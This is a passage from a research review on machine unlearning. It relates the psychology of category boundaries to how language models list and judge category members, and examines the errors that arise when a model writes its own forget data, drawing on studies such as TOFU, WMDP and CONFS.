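| Comparison | Members of A listed | Probability of A at 5 | Probability of A at 10 | Region where A is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With averages | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 0.73 | 0.05 | Below 5.5 |
| With exemplars | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 0.28 | 0.83 | Below 4.5 and above 9.2 |
| With averages | 1, 2, 3 | 0.27 | 0.007 | Below 4.5 |
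| With exemplars | 1, 2, 3 | 0.27 | 0.007 | Below 4.5 |

Listing the unusual member pulls A's average towards B. A then includes the case at 5, even though that case is closer to B's nearest member than to A's, but still excludes the case at 10. With exemplars, the unusual member gets its own region and has little effect elsewhere.

Remembering individual members helps only with members that someone has listed. The methods agree exactly in the last two rows because the numbers chosen there make each category a set of three evenly spaced points. With other numbers, their answers would differ somewhat, but they would still assign a case to B if it were far from every listed member of A and fairly close to B.

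This example illustrates the theories and does not model unlearning, which changes a network's weights and does not apply a rule for comparing cases.

### Which method people use

People seem to use both prototypes and exemplars, depending on how many examples there are and how well they know them. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that earlier experiments had favoured exemplar theory by analysing performance only after long practice and by using tiny categories. People can memorise every item in a category when there are only four.

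In one of their experiments, students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words into two groups of seven and heard after every answer whether they were right. For half the students, each group had an exception, a word that matched the other group's prototype in five of its six letters. Smith and Minda fitted a prototype model and an exemplar model to each student's answers in successive blocks of 56 trials. The table gives each model's average error for these students, where a lower number means a better fit.

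| Stage of learning | Prototype model | Exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| First 168 trials | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Last 168 trials (of 560) | 0.65 | 0.30 |

For more than 200 trials, the students put the exceptions in the wrong group about as reliably as they put ordinary words in the right one. By then they had seen each exception more than 16 times and heard a buzzer after each mistake. Later they learned the exceptions, and the exemplar model described their choices better than the prototype model did. When Smith and Minda used groups of only four words that were harder to tell apart, the prototype model had no advantage at any stage.

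Supporters of exemplar theory replied that one exemplar model could explain such shifts. Nosofsky and Johansen argue that similarity depends on context, because attention and sensitivity change as people learn. A prototype also tends to resemble many stored examples at once, so an exemplar model can predict good performance on it without storing an average. This flexibility makes the exemplar model harder to refute. However, Smith and Minda had already let its weights and sensitivity vary from one block to the next, and they found no setting that reproduced the students' early combination of high accuracy on prototypes and low accuracy on exceptions.

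In some experiments, people see examples of one category and then judge whether new patterns belong to it. Their acceptance falls steeply with distance from the prototype, and more steeply than the exemplar model predicted in Smith and Minda's analyses. Zaki and Nosofsky (2007) found that people keep learning during the test, which could explain much of the steepness. If a test includes many patterns close to the prototype, people may learn the category's centre from the test rather than from the original examples.

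The dispute between prototype and exemplar theories matters less for where a category ends than it might seem. Early in learning, the students put an exception in the wrong category even though they had seen it many times. Under either theory, they would have been no more likely to classify an exception correctly if it was not among the examples they saw.

### Cases on the edge

The formulas so far place a boundary by comparing two categories, but many everyday categories have no obvious contrasting category. Rosch and Mervis tried to find contrasts for the categories they studied by asking people what something might be if it was not, for example, a weapon. Those who could answer gave idiosyncratic replies that other people found unreasonable. Without a contrasting category, a person has to decide how similar an item must be to count as a member.

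People do not apply a steady standard when deciding whether something belongs to a category. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked the same people on two occasions whether various items belonged to categories such as vegetables and vehicles. People mostly agreed on clear members and clear non-members. On items of middling typicality, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers.

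The changes of mind are more informative than the disagreements, because people with precise private definitions could disagree with one another but would each give the same answer twice. A cutoff that shifts between occasions and between people explains both results. Suppose a person has a probability *p* of accepting an item on any occasion, independently of earlier answers. The chance that two answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% when *p* is 0.5 but under 10% when *p* is 0.95. Small shifts in the cutoff therefore change many answers about items near it and almost none about clear cases.

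Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these data and found that the chance of acceptance did rise with typicality along a curve of this kind. There were systematic departures from the curve, some because people gave unfamiliar items low typicality ratings and others because an item was associated with a category without belonging to it. Typicality therefore predicts membership well but is not the same thing. For example, a rare weapon can clearly be a weapon even if people are unlikely to mention it when asked for examples.

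If a subject has a blurred edge, the intended scope of a request to forget it would have no exact size, even for the person who made the request. Coverage and precision would still have fairly definite values for clear cases, but for borderline cases they would depend on whom the researcher asked and on which day.

### Categories built around a goal

Some categories are not based on resemblance. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) studied categories that people construct to achieve a goal, such as "things to sell at a garage sale". An outgrown bicycle, a spare toaster and a box of old records may all qualify, because the owner no longer wants them and someone else might.

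Ordinary categories follow patterns in the world. Feathers tend to come with wings and beaks, so someone who sees one can expect the others. Barsalou points out that ad hoc categories do not follow these patterns. A buyer can infer very little about an object's shape, material or use from the fact that it is for sale in a driveway.

Barsalou also found that such categories are much less established in memory than ordinary ones, with weaker links from the category to its members and from the members to the category. A toaster readily brings kitchen appliances to mind, but not garage sales. Few things to sell come to mind from the category's name alone, so a person listing them has to work some of them out, perhaps by walking through the house.

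These categories still have better and worse members. In a further 1985 study, Barsalou found that the best members of goal-derived categories are those closest to an ideal, the quality that best serves the goal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, so the best examples are those with the fewest calories, and the average diet food is only a mediocre example. Similarity to the average predicts typicality well for fruit or furniture, but it did not explain typicality in the goal-derived categories once Barsalou took ideals into account.

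"Knowledge useful for causing harm" looks like a category of this kind, though this is an inference, since none of these psychologists studied hazardous knowledge. A property of a virus, a method for keeping a sample stable and a gap in a supplier's customer checks come from different fields, are described in different vocabulary and would appear in different documents. They belong together because they could all serve the same plan. The WMDP experts likewise started from a threat model.

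Whether a text belongs in the category would also depend on what its reader already knows and still lacks. An ordinary description of a laboratory technique may be the most useful text for someone who lacks only that technique, but of little use to someone who also lacks the other necessary knowledge. Resemblance to other dangerous texts would not reveal this difference, and neither would a longer list of examples unless it happened to include that technique.

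A similarity model could group items that serve the same goal if it had a feature for how well each item serves that goal and gave that feature nearly all the attention. The garage-sale items would then be close together, and so would the virus, the storage method and the supplier's checks. But someone would first have to set each item's value on that feature by working out whether the item would help a person carry out the plan. The model would sort the items correctly only because someone had already made this difficult judgement.

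This inference has limits, because much hazardous biology does cluster. Papers on dangerous pathogens share vocabulary, methods and citations. "Research on dangerous viruses" is an ordinary subject, and typical examples would probably cover much of it. People who assess biological threats for a living may also know the goal-based category as well as other people know furniture. The trouble is likely to be greatest where the subject and the goal differ, as with virus research that is harmless, or a logistical detail that serves the goal but falls outside the subject.

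## Do language models draw category boundaries where people do?

For ordinary categories, language models and people mostly agree on what belongs. They agree less on which members are typical, and the lists of members that models produce differ from people's and tend to cover a narrower range. Most procedures for writing a forget set from a concept's name begin with such a list, so a model can leave out items it would have accepted as members if asked about them individually.

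### One study of listing, rating and judging

In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) tested listing, typicality and membership on the same categories. They asked 365 Italian speakers to list members of 187 categories of everyday things, such as dogs, firs and drinking glasses. Each answer got an availability score, which is higher the more people gave the answer and the earlier they gave it. Eight models then listed members of the same categories.

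To test membership, a program wrote a sentence stating that up to ten of the people's most available answers were types of some category. It tried every possible category in the sentence and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as the model's choice. To test typicality, the program compared two sentences, one about the most available member of a category and one about the least available. The model passed if it assigned the first a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

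The table gives results for five of the models, in percent. "Close pairs" are those in which the two members had similar availability scores.

| Model | Overlap with people's top five | Correct category out of 187 | Correct category out of 12 broad ones | More typical member, close pairs | More typical member, distant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 96 | 63 | 45 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21 | 95 | 64 | 59 | 70 |
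| Mistral-7B | 13 | 89 | 59 | 41 | 53 |
| Nemo-12B | 24 | 95 | 46 | 43 | 69 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 19 | 98 | 57 | 49 | 69 |

The models could nearly always identify a category from its members, but they were much worse at identifying the members people think of from the category. Part of this gap comes from the tests, because many Italian names for category members contain the category's name, as "Christmas fir" does in English, which gives away the answer. The models did worse with 12 broad categories such as plants and vehicles, where the names help less, even though they had fewer options.

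The overlap figures are also hard to interpret, because nobody measured how closely a second group of Italians would have agreed with the first. For dogs, people's top five were the Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo's list included three of these, plus the beagle and Siberian husky. This difference is weak evidence that the model's concept of a dog differs from people's.

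Some of the disagreement arises because a model can list more real members of a category than people do. Llama-3.1-70B listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while people produced five. But on average a third of the models' answers never appeared in a large collection of Italian text, and Pedrotti and colleagues treated these as probable inventions. One of their examples is "red California fir", which they think the model built on the pattern of "red fir" and "Douglas fir". The Italian phrase may well be an invention, but the California red fir is a real tree. A filter based on how often people write about something can therefore remove rare members along with false ones.

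### Narrower lists

Newer models' lists also have less range than people's. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82 people who had three minutes to name as many animals as possible. The models had no time limit, but the researchers sampled the length of each model's list from the lengths of the human lists. They ran every model at eight temperatures and, to get more varied answers, told it to play a person with one of 30 occupations.

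They turned each animal's name into an embedding and measured how far the animals in a list lay from the list's average. People's lists were the most spread out and GPT-4o's were the most tightly clustered. The gap between Gemini and people was less than a third of the gap between GPT-4o and people. Consecutive animals also differed more in meaning in people's lists than in the models' lists. At some temperatures a model matched people on one measure, but at no temperature did a model match them on every measure.

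The distances show that the lists were narrow, but not that they were typical. A list of 30 deep-sea fish would be as tightly clustered as a list of 30 pets. The role-playing may also have narrowed the lists, since a model answering as a farmer might keep to farm animals. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) summarises an earlier animal-naming study that points in a similar direction, although it measured networks of associations built from the lists. The models' networks were more rigid than people's and had weaker local links.

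### Why familiar answers crowd out rare ones

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) traces part of this narrowness to the people who rate models' answers. Developers use these ratings to turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant. If raters prefer familiar wording, training on their preferences should make familiar answers more common, even when an unusual answer is just as good.

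To check this, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They then fitted the helpfulness rating *r* of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* with the formula

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

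Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is the answer's true usefulness, π<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under a base model, and ε is noise. A positive α means raters reward an answer for being predictable. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

The usual method of training on preferences maximises the reward while penalising departures from the base model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With the reward above, the best possible result of that training is

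$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which raises probabilities that were already high and lowers the rest. Suppose three equally useful answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the base model. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The rarest answer then comes up about once in 46 attempts instead of once in 10.

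Putting 0.57 into this formula won't predict how narrow a real model will be, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. "Typical" also means something different here than in psychology. A penguin is an atypical bird, but people often write about penguins, so a model may readily name one. A model is more likely to leave out a rare technique that is central to a dangerous plan, because little text mentions it.

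*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, produce output that is more varied than the data they should imitate, though it also notes that preference training has been shown to reduce variety.

Different instructions can recover some of the lost variety. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues, prompts the model for several answers along with the probability of each, which raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. A forget set, though, requires the model to name more of the members, and a later test of this was less encouraging. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how many of the correct answers to simple questions a model produced. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of them when simply asked for all the answers, and 77.6% when given the original *Verbalized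 Sampling* prompt. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

These results also show that models can list nearly everything in a small category. One answer covered about 6% of the total, which suggests that each question had around 16 correct answers. A model can work through a category of that size and a person can tell when it has finished, but neither is true of biosecurity.

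### Would a second model fill the gaps?

A developer might combine several models' answers to get a fuller list, but this would help only if the models left out different things. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models' answers to open-ended prompts are strikingly alike. In its best-known example, answers to the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two groups.

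Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the data and did not find the two groups, whether they plotted the answers, ran clustering methods or had a language model label what each answer compared time to. They also objected that the original work compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe. With a stricter baseline, much of the similarity disappeared but some remained.

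Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether models converge to a worrying degree. They found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, contrary to the original study's conclusion that developers need to change the training. The remaining similarity is a reason not to assume that two models' omissions from a forget set are independent. Neither study measured whether models omit the same members of a category.

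### Rating typicality

Typicality measured in a model's internal representations usually matches human judgments only weakly, but the ratings a chatbot gives when asked can match them fairly well. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) found a modest effect in early models. The review by Pedrotti and colleagues lists correlations with human ratings of 0.24 to 0.41 for that study and 0.60 to 0.64 for a 2024 study of ChatGPT.

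Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, ran the largest comparison of language models with the classic psychological data. They digitised ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories, collected in the 1970s by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They then took embeddings of these items from more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion weights.

To test whether the models separated categories as people do, the researchers sorted the embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for a match no better than chance and 1 for identical groupings. Each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, a small model from 2018 that processes text but does not generate it, reached 0.60.

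To test typicality, the researchers compared people's ratings of how typical an item is of its category with the similarity between the embeddings of the item's name, such as "robin", and the category's name, "bird". The correlation was mostly below 0.15 in text-generating models and 0.38 in BERT. The layers that separated categories best were worse at reflecting typicality than the input layer.

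So the models' representations contain the rough outlines of ordinary categories, but similarity to the category's name only weakly predicts which members people find typical. This result is limited because most of these figures come from the input layer, where each word has a fixed embedding regardless of context. A model may still be able to identify a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin even if the input embeddings of the two words are equally close to that of "bird". The method needs access to embeddings, so Shani and colleagues could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

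They also argue that models compress categories more aggressively than people and lose nuance as a result. Their evidence is a score that adds the number of bits needed to describe the grouping to the average spread within each group. The models' clusters scored better than human categories. But the clustering method, k-means, minimises that spread, so its clusters have an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The score is therefore weak evidence that models discard unusual members.

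Models still have difficulty rating typicality outside simple lists of objects. In *Hey, guess what*, Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge how typical events are, and the models could not do so accurately in most experimental settings. Events are less like Rosch's fruit and furniture than dog breeds are, but they may be closer to hazardous knowledge, much of which concerns what someone might do.

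### Defining a concept and applying it

Membership is harder to judge when the concept is a rule rather than a familiar kind of object. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

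Mancoridis and colleagues then had the model apply only the concepts it had defined correctly. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, for instance, and behavioural scientists labelled online forum posts for psychological biases.

| Task | What the model had to do | Reported failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
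| Generate | Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The classification error rate looks worst because the researchers doubled it, so that 1 means guessing. The models classified about 72% of the examples correctly. Results varied between models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

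In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then correctly judged that the line did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this pattern a "potemkin", after the fake villages, and argue that no human misunderstanding would produce it. A few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. The same questions are weaker evidence of a model's understanding if its errors follow other patterns.

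Mancoridis and colleagues' argument would be stronger with human scores. They rely on examples of failures that they say a person who understood the concept would avoid. That is convincing for rhyme, but careful readers could disagree about whether a stranger's forum post displays a psychological bias, and people change their own answers about borderline members even of categories such as vegetables.

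In this test, models that correctly defined a concept still failed 40% of the time when they had to produce examples of it. This casts doubt on whether a model that gives a sensible definition of biosecurity can also write a suitable forget set for unlearning. The 40% figure does not carry over directly, because the examples had to meet conditions that made the task harder than writing about a subject. All seven models are also old, and no published study appears to have repeated the test on newer ones.

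### Does a model accept its own examples?

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was an example. The two answers conflicted in about 11% of cases on average, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up with newer models and many more concepts, reports 12 tests of this kind on ten models. The tests used 491 concepts that the models had picked out of questions in existing benchmarks. The table gives results for three of the tests. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

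| What the model wrote and then judged | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An example of the concept | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| A non-example | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| A list of examples | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

If chance is 50%, an average of 0.89 means the models accepted about 95% of their own examples. The prompt required each example to be clear but "not a standard textbook or canonical one", so this is some evidence that models can produce and recognise less typical members when asked.

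The models rejected about a fifth of their own lists. The items in those lists may be no worse than single examples, because one bad item is enough to make a model reject the whole list. If a model accepts each item 95% of the time and a list has five independent items, it will accept the whole list about 77% of the time.

These figures may overstate how consistent the models are. In all three tests the consistent answer is "yes", even for non-examples, where the question is whether the text is an invalid example. A model that tended to say "yes" regardless of the question would therefore score well, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. The scores for single models are also imprecise, with standard errors of up to 0.19, so the table's ranking of the three models is unreliable.

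Consistency does not guarantee correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency scores with how often it repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. More consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. The pattern held between models but not between concepts within one model, and it became much weaker without one of the 12 tests, which checks whether a model endorses incomplete reasoning. With only ten models, this is suggestive at most, but it is plausible, because a model that wrongly counts something as part of a concept will probably write it down and then approve it when checking.

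### Accepting a member and thinking of it

These tests start from what the model wrote, so they cannot detect what it left out. *RankAlign* (2025) criticises earlier work for this reason and argues that how a model generates answers and how it checks them should agree across all possible answers.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) explains why checking answers differs from generating them. A model that checks answers can judge each one separately and accept them all, but a model that generates answers has to divide a total probability of 1 among them, so giving more to one correct answer leaves less for the others. The paper counts a generator as consistent if it gives some probability to every answer the model considers valid and none to the rest.

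By that standard, a perfectly consistent model can still write a very incomplete list. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether each of the 20 weapons in Rosch and Mervis's study is a weapon. Suppose also that when asked to name one, it gives each of the five most familiar with probability 0.18, and the other 15 share the remaining 0.10 equally. In 50 independent attempts, the chance that it names a particular one of those 15, such as poison, is about 28%. On average, 11 of the 15 would be missing from the resulting list.

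Asking the model for a list without repeats, or using an outline that divides the category into parts, would do better than independent attempts. A filter applied afterwards would make no difference, because it can remove items the model rejects but cannot add members the model never wrote down.

### Prototypes or exemplars?

The published evidence does not settle whether prototype theory or exemplar theory better describes how language models treat categories. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) comes closest to supporting prototype theory. It derived representations of objects from language models and sorted the objects into categories by several methods. A method based on prototypes did best, sorting about 91% of objects correctly on one set of categories and 92% on another. This shows that a summary of each category is enough to sort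 most objects. But the researchers chose the sorting method, so the result does not show that a model sorts objects that way when it answers a question.

By contrast, *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that models form new words by analogy with words they know. This resembles exemplar theory, but forming words is a very different task from deciding what counts as a weapon. Shani and colleagues state that their own results are compatible with either theory.

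The narrow lists seem to fit prototype theory because they stay near a centre. But exemplar theory can also account for a preference for central members, and a model could list those members first because the training text mentions them often, without comparing members at all. Even close agreement with people would not show which explanation is right, since a model may give the same verdicts for different reasons. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) makes this point about sentences such as "Lions have manes" and "Lions are male". People accept the first and reject the second, although the second is true of more lions.

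A decisive test would resemble Smith and Minda's experiment, in which each group of nonsense words had an exception. None of the studies above teaches a model such exceptions and then checks how it treats new cases near them.

### Atypical members and unlearning

No published study appears to have tested whether unlearning misses atypical members of a concept more often than typical ones. It is reasonable to guess that it does, because models list familiar things more readily and unlearning acts directly only on what the forget set contains. But the update could reduce the difference if its effects spread to members outside the set, or increase it if they spread mainly to members that resemble the set.

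The nearest work concerns classifiers. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) considers requests to forget a concept that does not match the labels the classifier learned. For example, a request might cover several of the model's classes, while the data supplied for forgetting comes from only some of them. Simple methods gave results similar to retraining without the data when the labels and the concept matched, but the concept's data was harder to unlearn when they did not. The paper addresses incomplete boundaries but does not compare typical and atypical members of a concept.

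Such a comparison on a language model would have to account for how well the model had learned each member before unlearning. Typical members appear more often in training text, so a model may learn them more thoroughly and take longer to forget them. A simple count of surviving facts could then be higher for typical members, even if the forget set had covered the atypical ones poorly.

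## What errors enter when a model's own text is the forget data?

When a model writes its own forget data, the best-documented error is invented facts that the target model never learned. Training on them can damage knowledge that the developer wanted to keep. Repetition and uniform phrasing cause harm in some experiments and little in others. Safety training may lead a model to avoid the material that a forget set needs most, but the studies of these procedures did not measure this.

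### Facts the model never learned

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of including facts the model had never learned, using the same controlled version of TOFU as for incomplete requests. The request already contained five facts that the model had learned about each target author. The researchers added the five facts that they had kept out of its training, then ran gradient ascent for 60 steps.

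The additions hardly changed how well the model forgot the known facts. The average probability of the correct answers was 0.292 with the additions and 0.312 without them. But for authors the model hadn't been asked to forget, it fell to 0.412 with the additions and 0.658 without. The damage looks smaller in the model's generated text, because the model could often still produce answers to which it now gave a much lower probability. Its generated answers about these other authors contained 61% of the correct wording with the additions and 64% without.

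The reason lies in the gradients. The gradient of a forget set is the average of its items' gradients. If *n*<sub>K</sub> of the *n* items are known facts and *n*<sub>N</sub> are facts the model never learned, the error on the retained facts changes by approximately

$$\Delta L(\text{retained}) \approx \eta\left(\frac{n_K}{n}\,\langle g_K,\, g_{\text{retained}}\rangle + \frac{n_N}{n}\,\langle g_N,\, g_{\text{retained}}\rangle\right)$$

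The second inner product was much larger than the first throughout the run. Kim and colleagues explain that the gradient of a known fact falls mostly on weights specific to that fact, so it overlaps little with the gradients of other facts. A fact the model never learned has no such weights, so its gradient falls on weights that the model uses to answer questions in general.

The size of the gradients probably matters too. Gradient ascent pushes down the score of each word in an answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the word's current probability. If a word in a known fact has a *p* of 0.995, the push starts at 0.005. If a word in an answer the model never learned has a *p* of 0.2, the push starts at 0.8, which is 160 times as strong. Early in training, gradient ascent therefore acts most strongly on answers the model was unlikely to give anyway.

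Kim and colleagues also measured how much of each model-written TOFU set lay outside the facts the model had learned. Before unlearning, the average probability of correct answers about the other authors was 0.989. The table also shows this average after two kinds of unlearning.

| Forget set | Items outside the known facts | Rise in loss on retained facts | Retained facts after gradient ascent | Retained facts after gradient difference |
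|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 91% | 3.53 | 0.527 | 0.759 |
| RWKU-style prompting | 68% | 0.31 | 0.368 | 0.768 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 | 0.621 | 0.781 |
| TOFU's own pairs | 0% | – | 0.331 | 0.843 |

The loss started at 0.45 and rose more when the share of outside items was larger, though not in proportion. Free recall raised the loss 11 times as much as RWKU-style prompting, though its share of outside items was only a third larger. Gradient direction may explain this. The gradient of free recall's outside items had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with that of the retained facts, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.28 for CONFS. An invented item from free recall therefore probably does more harm than one from CONFS.

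The results of the full unlearning runs are less consistent. Under gradient ascent, TOFU's own pairs did the most damage to retained facts, although the model had learned everything in them. Gradient ascent has no term that protects other knowledge, so even perfectly accurate data can ruin a model if training goes on long enough. Gradient difference has such a term, and under it the damage from the four sets follows the order expected from their shares of outside items.

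The percentages also overstate how much the models invented, because the strict matching could count a true fragment of a TOFU answer as outside the known facts.

The published remedy is the consistency check in CONFS, which nearly doubled the set's precision, to 0.430. A stricter threshold raised precision only to 0.464 and lowered coverage slightly.

Whether the check protects retained knowledge depends on the unlearning method. With NPO, the check raised the average probability of correct answers about other authors from 0.499 to 0.681, though the model also forgot less about the target authors. With gradient difference, the check lowered that probability from 0.892 to 0.781. Gradient difference explicitly trains on retained facts, which may already have prevented most of the harm the check was meant to prevent.

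The consistency check is designed to accept false answers if the model gives them repeatedly. This is defensible for privacy, since a false claim about someone can hurt them as much as a true one. But a model can also be consistent without having learned anything about the person. Suppose its training data doesn't say which language an author writes in, but the author has an Italian name. The model may answer "Italian" five times out of five. Training against that answer would weaken a general association between names and languages, which the model also uses for other people.

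Invented content seems to do less damage when the targets are famous people. Kim and colleagues compared CONFS with RWKU's own model-written text on ten public figures. After gradient ascent, the models' answers to direct questions about the targets contained 6.0% of the correct wording with CONFS and 6.5% with the benchmark's text. For neighbouring knowledge, the figures were 35.4% and 34.7%. The results with NPO were just as close. CONFS produced clearly more forgetting only with rejection tuning, which trains the model to reply that it does not know. The figures for the targets were then 36.8% with CONFS and 52.5% with the benchmark's text. But neighbouring knowledge was also lower with CONFS, at 48.8% against 52.9%, so the benchmark's text did not do noticeably more damage under any of the three methods. Training data includes a great deal about celebrities, so model-written text about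 them presumably contains less invention. The risk is probably greater for private individuals, about whom the training data may include only a few facts.

### Saying the same thing many times

A model that writes thousands of passages on one subject can also repeat the same points, much as its lists of category members stay near familiar examples. The outline in the textbook pipeline is meant to prevent this. To test whether the outline also improves unlearning, Zhu and colleagues removed its steps one after another and averaged utility, their combined score for forgetting and general ability, over two models and three unlearning methods.

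| Version of the pipeline | Biology, Self-BLEU | Biology, utility | Cybersecurity, Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| Without bullet points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| Also without reader levels | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Also without subdomains | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

The text became more repetitive in both subjects, but utility fell only in biology. Even there, the most repetitive set did better than the two intermediate ones.

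Three-quarters of the total fall in utility in biology came from one combination, representation rerouting on Llama3, where utility dropped from 21.4 to 5.0. The average across the other combinations fell only from 17.1 to 16.0. Under RMU, both models forgot more without the outline. Mistral's accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 25.1% instead of 30.9%, and Llama3's fell to 40.9% instead of 49.2%.

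For Harry Potter, Zhu and colleagues compared the full pipeline only with a version without the outline. Utility fell from 28.1 to 21.7 when the outline was removed, and rerouting on Llama3 again had the largest drop. Variety therefore seems to matter a lot for some combinations of model and method and hardly at all for others.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of content. Without subdomains, GPT-4o-mini may repeat itself more and also write about different parts of biosecurity. Self-BLEU measures shared word sequences, so a set that states one fact in 50 different ways would score well.

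### One sentence pattern

Many of the procedures produce facts in a standard form, such as a question about a person's birthplace followed by a one-line answer. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that unlearning on such data can suppress that form more than the facts themselves.

They worked with TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name, which have nearly identical wording from one author to the next. They divided each answer into template words, such as "the author's full name is", and keywords, meaning the name itself. They then tracked the ratio

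$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

in which each *L* is the model's average error on those words. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the training was making the template unlikely faster than the name. A model in this state fails the test questions because it can no longer begin the answer.

Such forgetting is fragile. When Yoon and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on harmless sentences of the same form about other authors, the models produced the template again, often with the forgotten names. Training on different facts about the same authors restored far less. Earlier work had attributed this kind of recovery mainly to shared subject matter.

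The remedy is to vary the phrasing before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. Their similarity to the sentences used in the further training fell from 0.45 to 0.22, where 1 means identical text, and the loss ratio then settled near 1. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, the names no longer came back.

The model also forgot in fewer steps, which preserved more of its other knowledge. On facts about the other TOFU authors, the average of three scores was 0.313 with varied phrasing and 0.161 with the original questions. Both averages are low, so varied phrasing reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

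Xu and colleagues offer some support using BiForget's specific-statement mode, in which the target model rephrases the TOFU pairs. They used TOFU's 0-to-1 measure of how closely the unlearned model resembles one that never saw the facts. On the smallest split, rephrasing raised this score under all five unlearning methods. Four of the scores rose by between 0.02 and 0.13. OBLIVIATE's score rose from 0.08 to 0.92, but on the largest split it rose only from 0.81 to 0.82. The rephrased sets also contain more text than the originals, so part of any gain could come from extra training data.

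These results concern short questions and answers. Wording seems to matter much less for longer technical text. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Zephyr-7B paraphrase WMDP's expert-made texts, then used the paraphrases to make the same model forget. Under both NPO and RMU, its WMDP and MMLU scores were about the same as with the original texts. Hiding up to roughly 30% of the words in the originals also made little difference.

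In this experiment, experts chose the content and the model supplied only the wording, and the resulting forget set still worked. So when a model-written set does worse than an expert-made one, the model's choice of content is a likelier cause than its wording.

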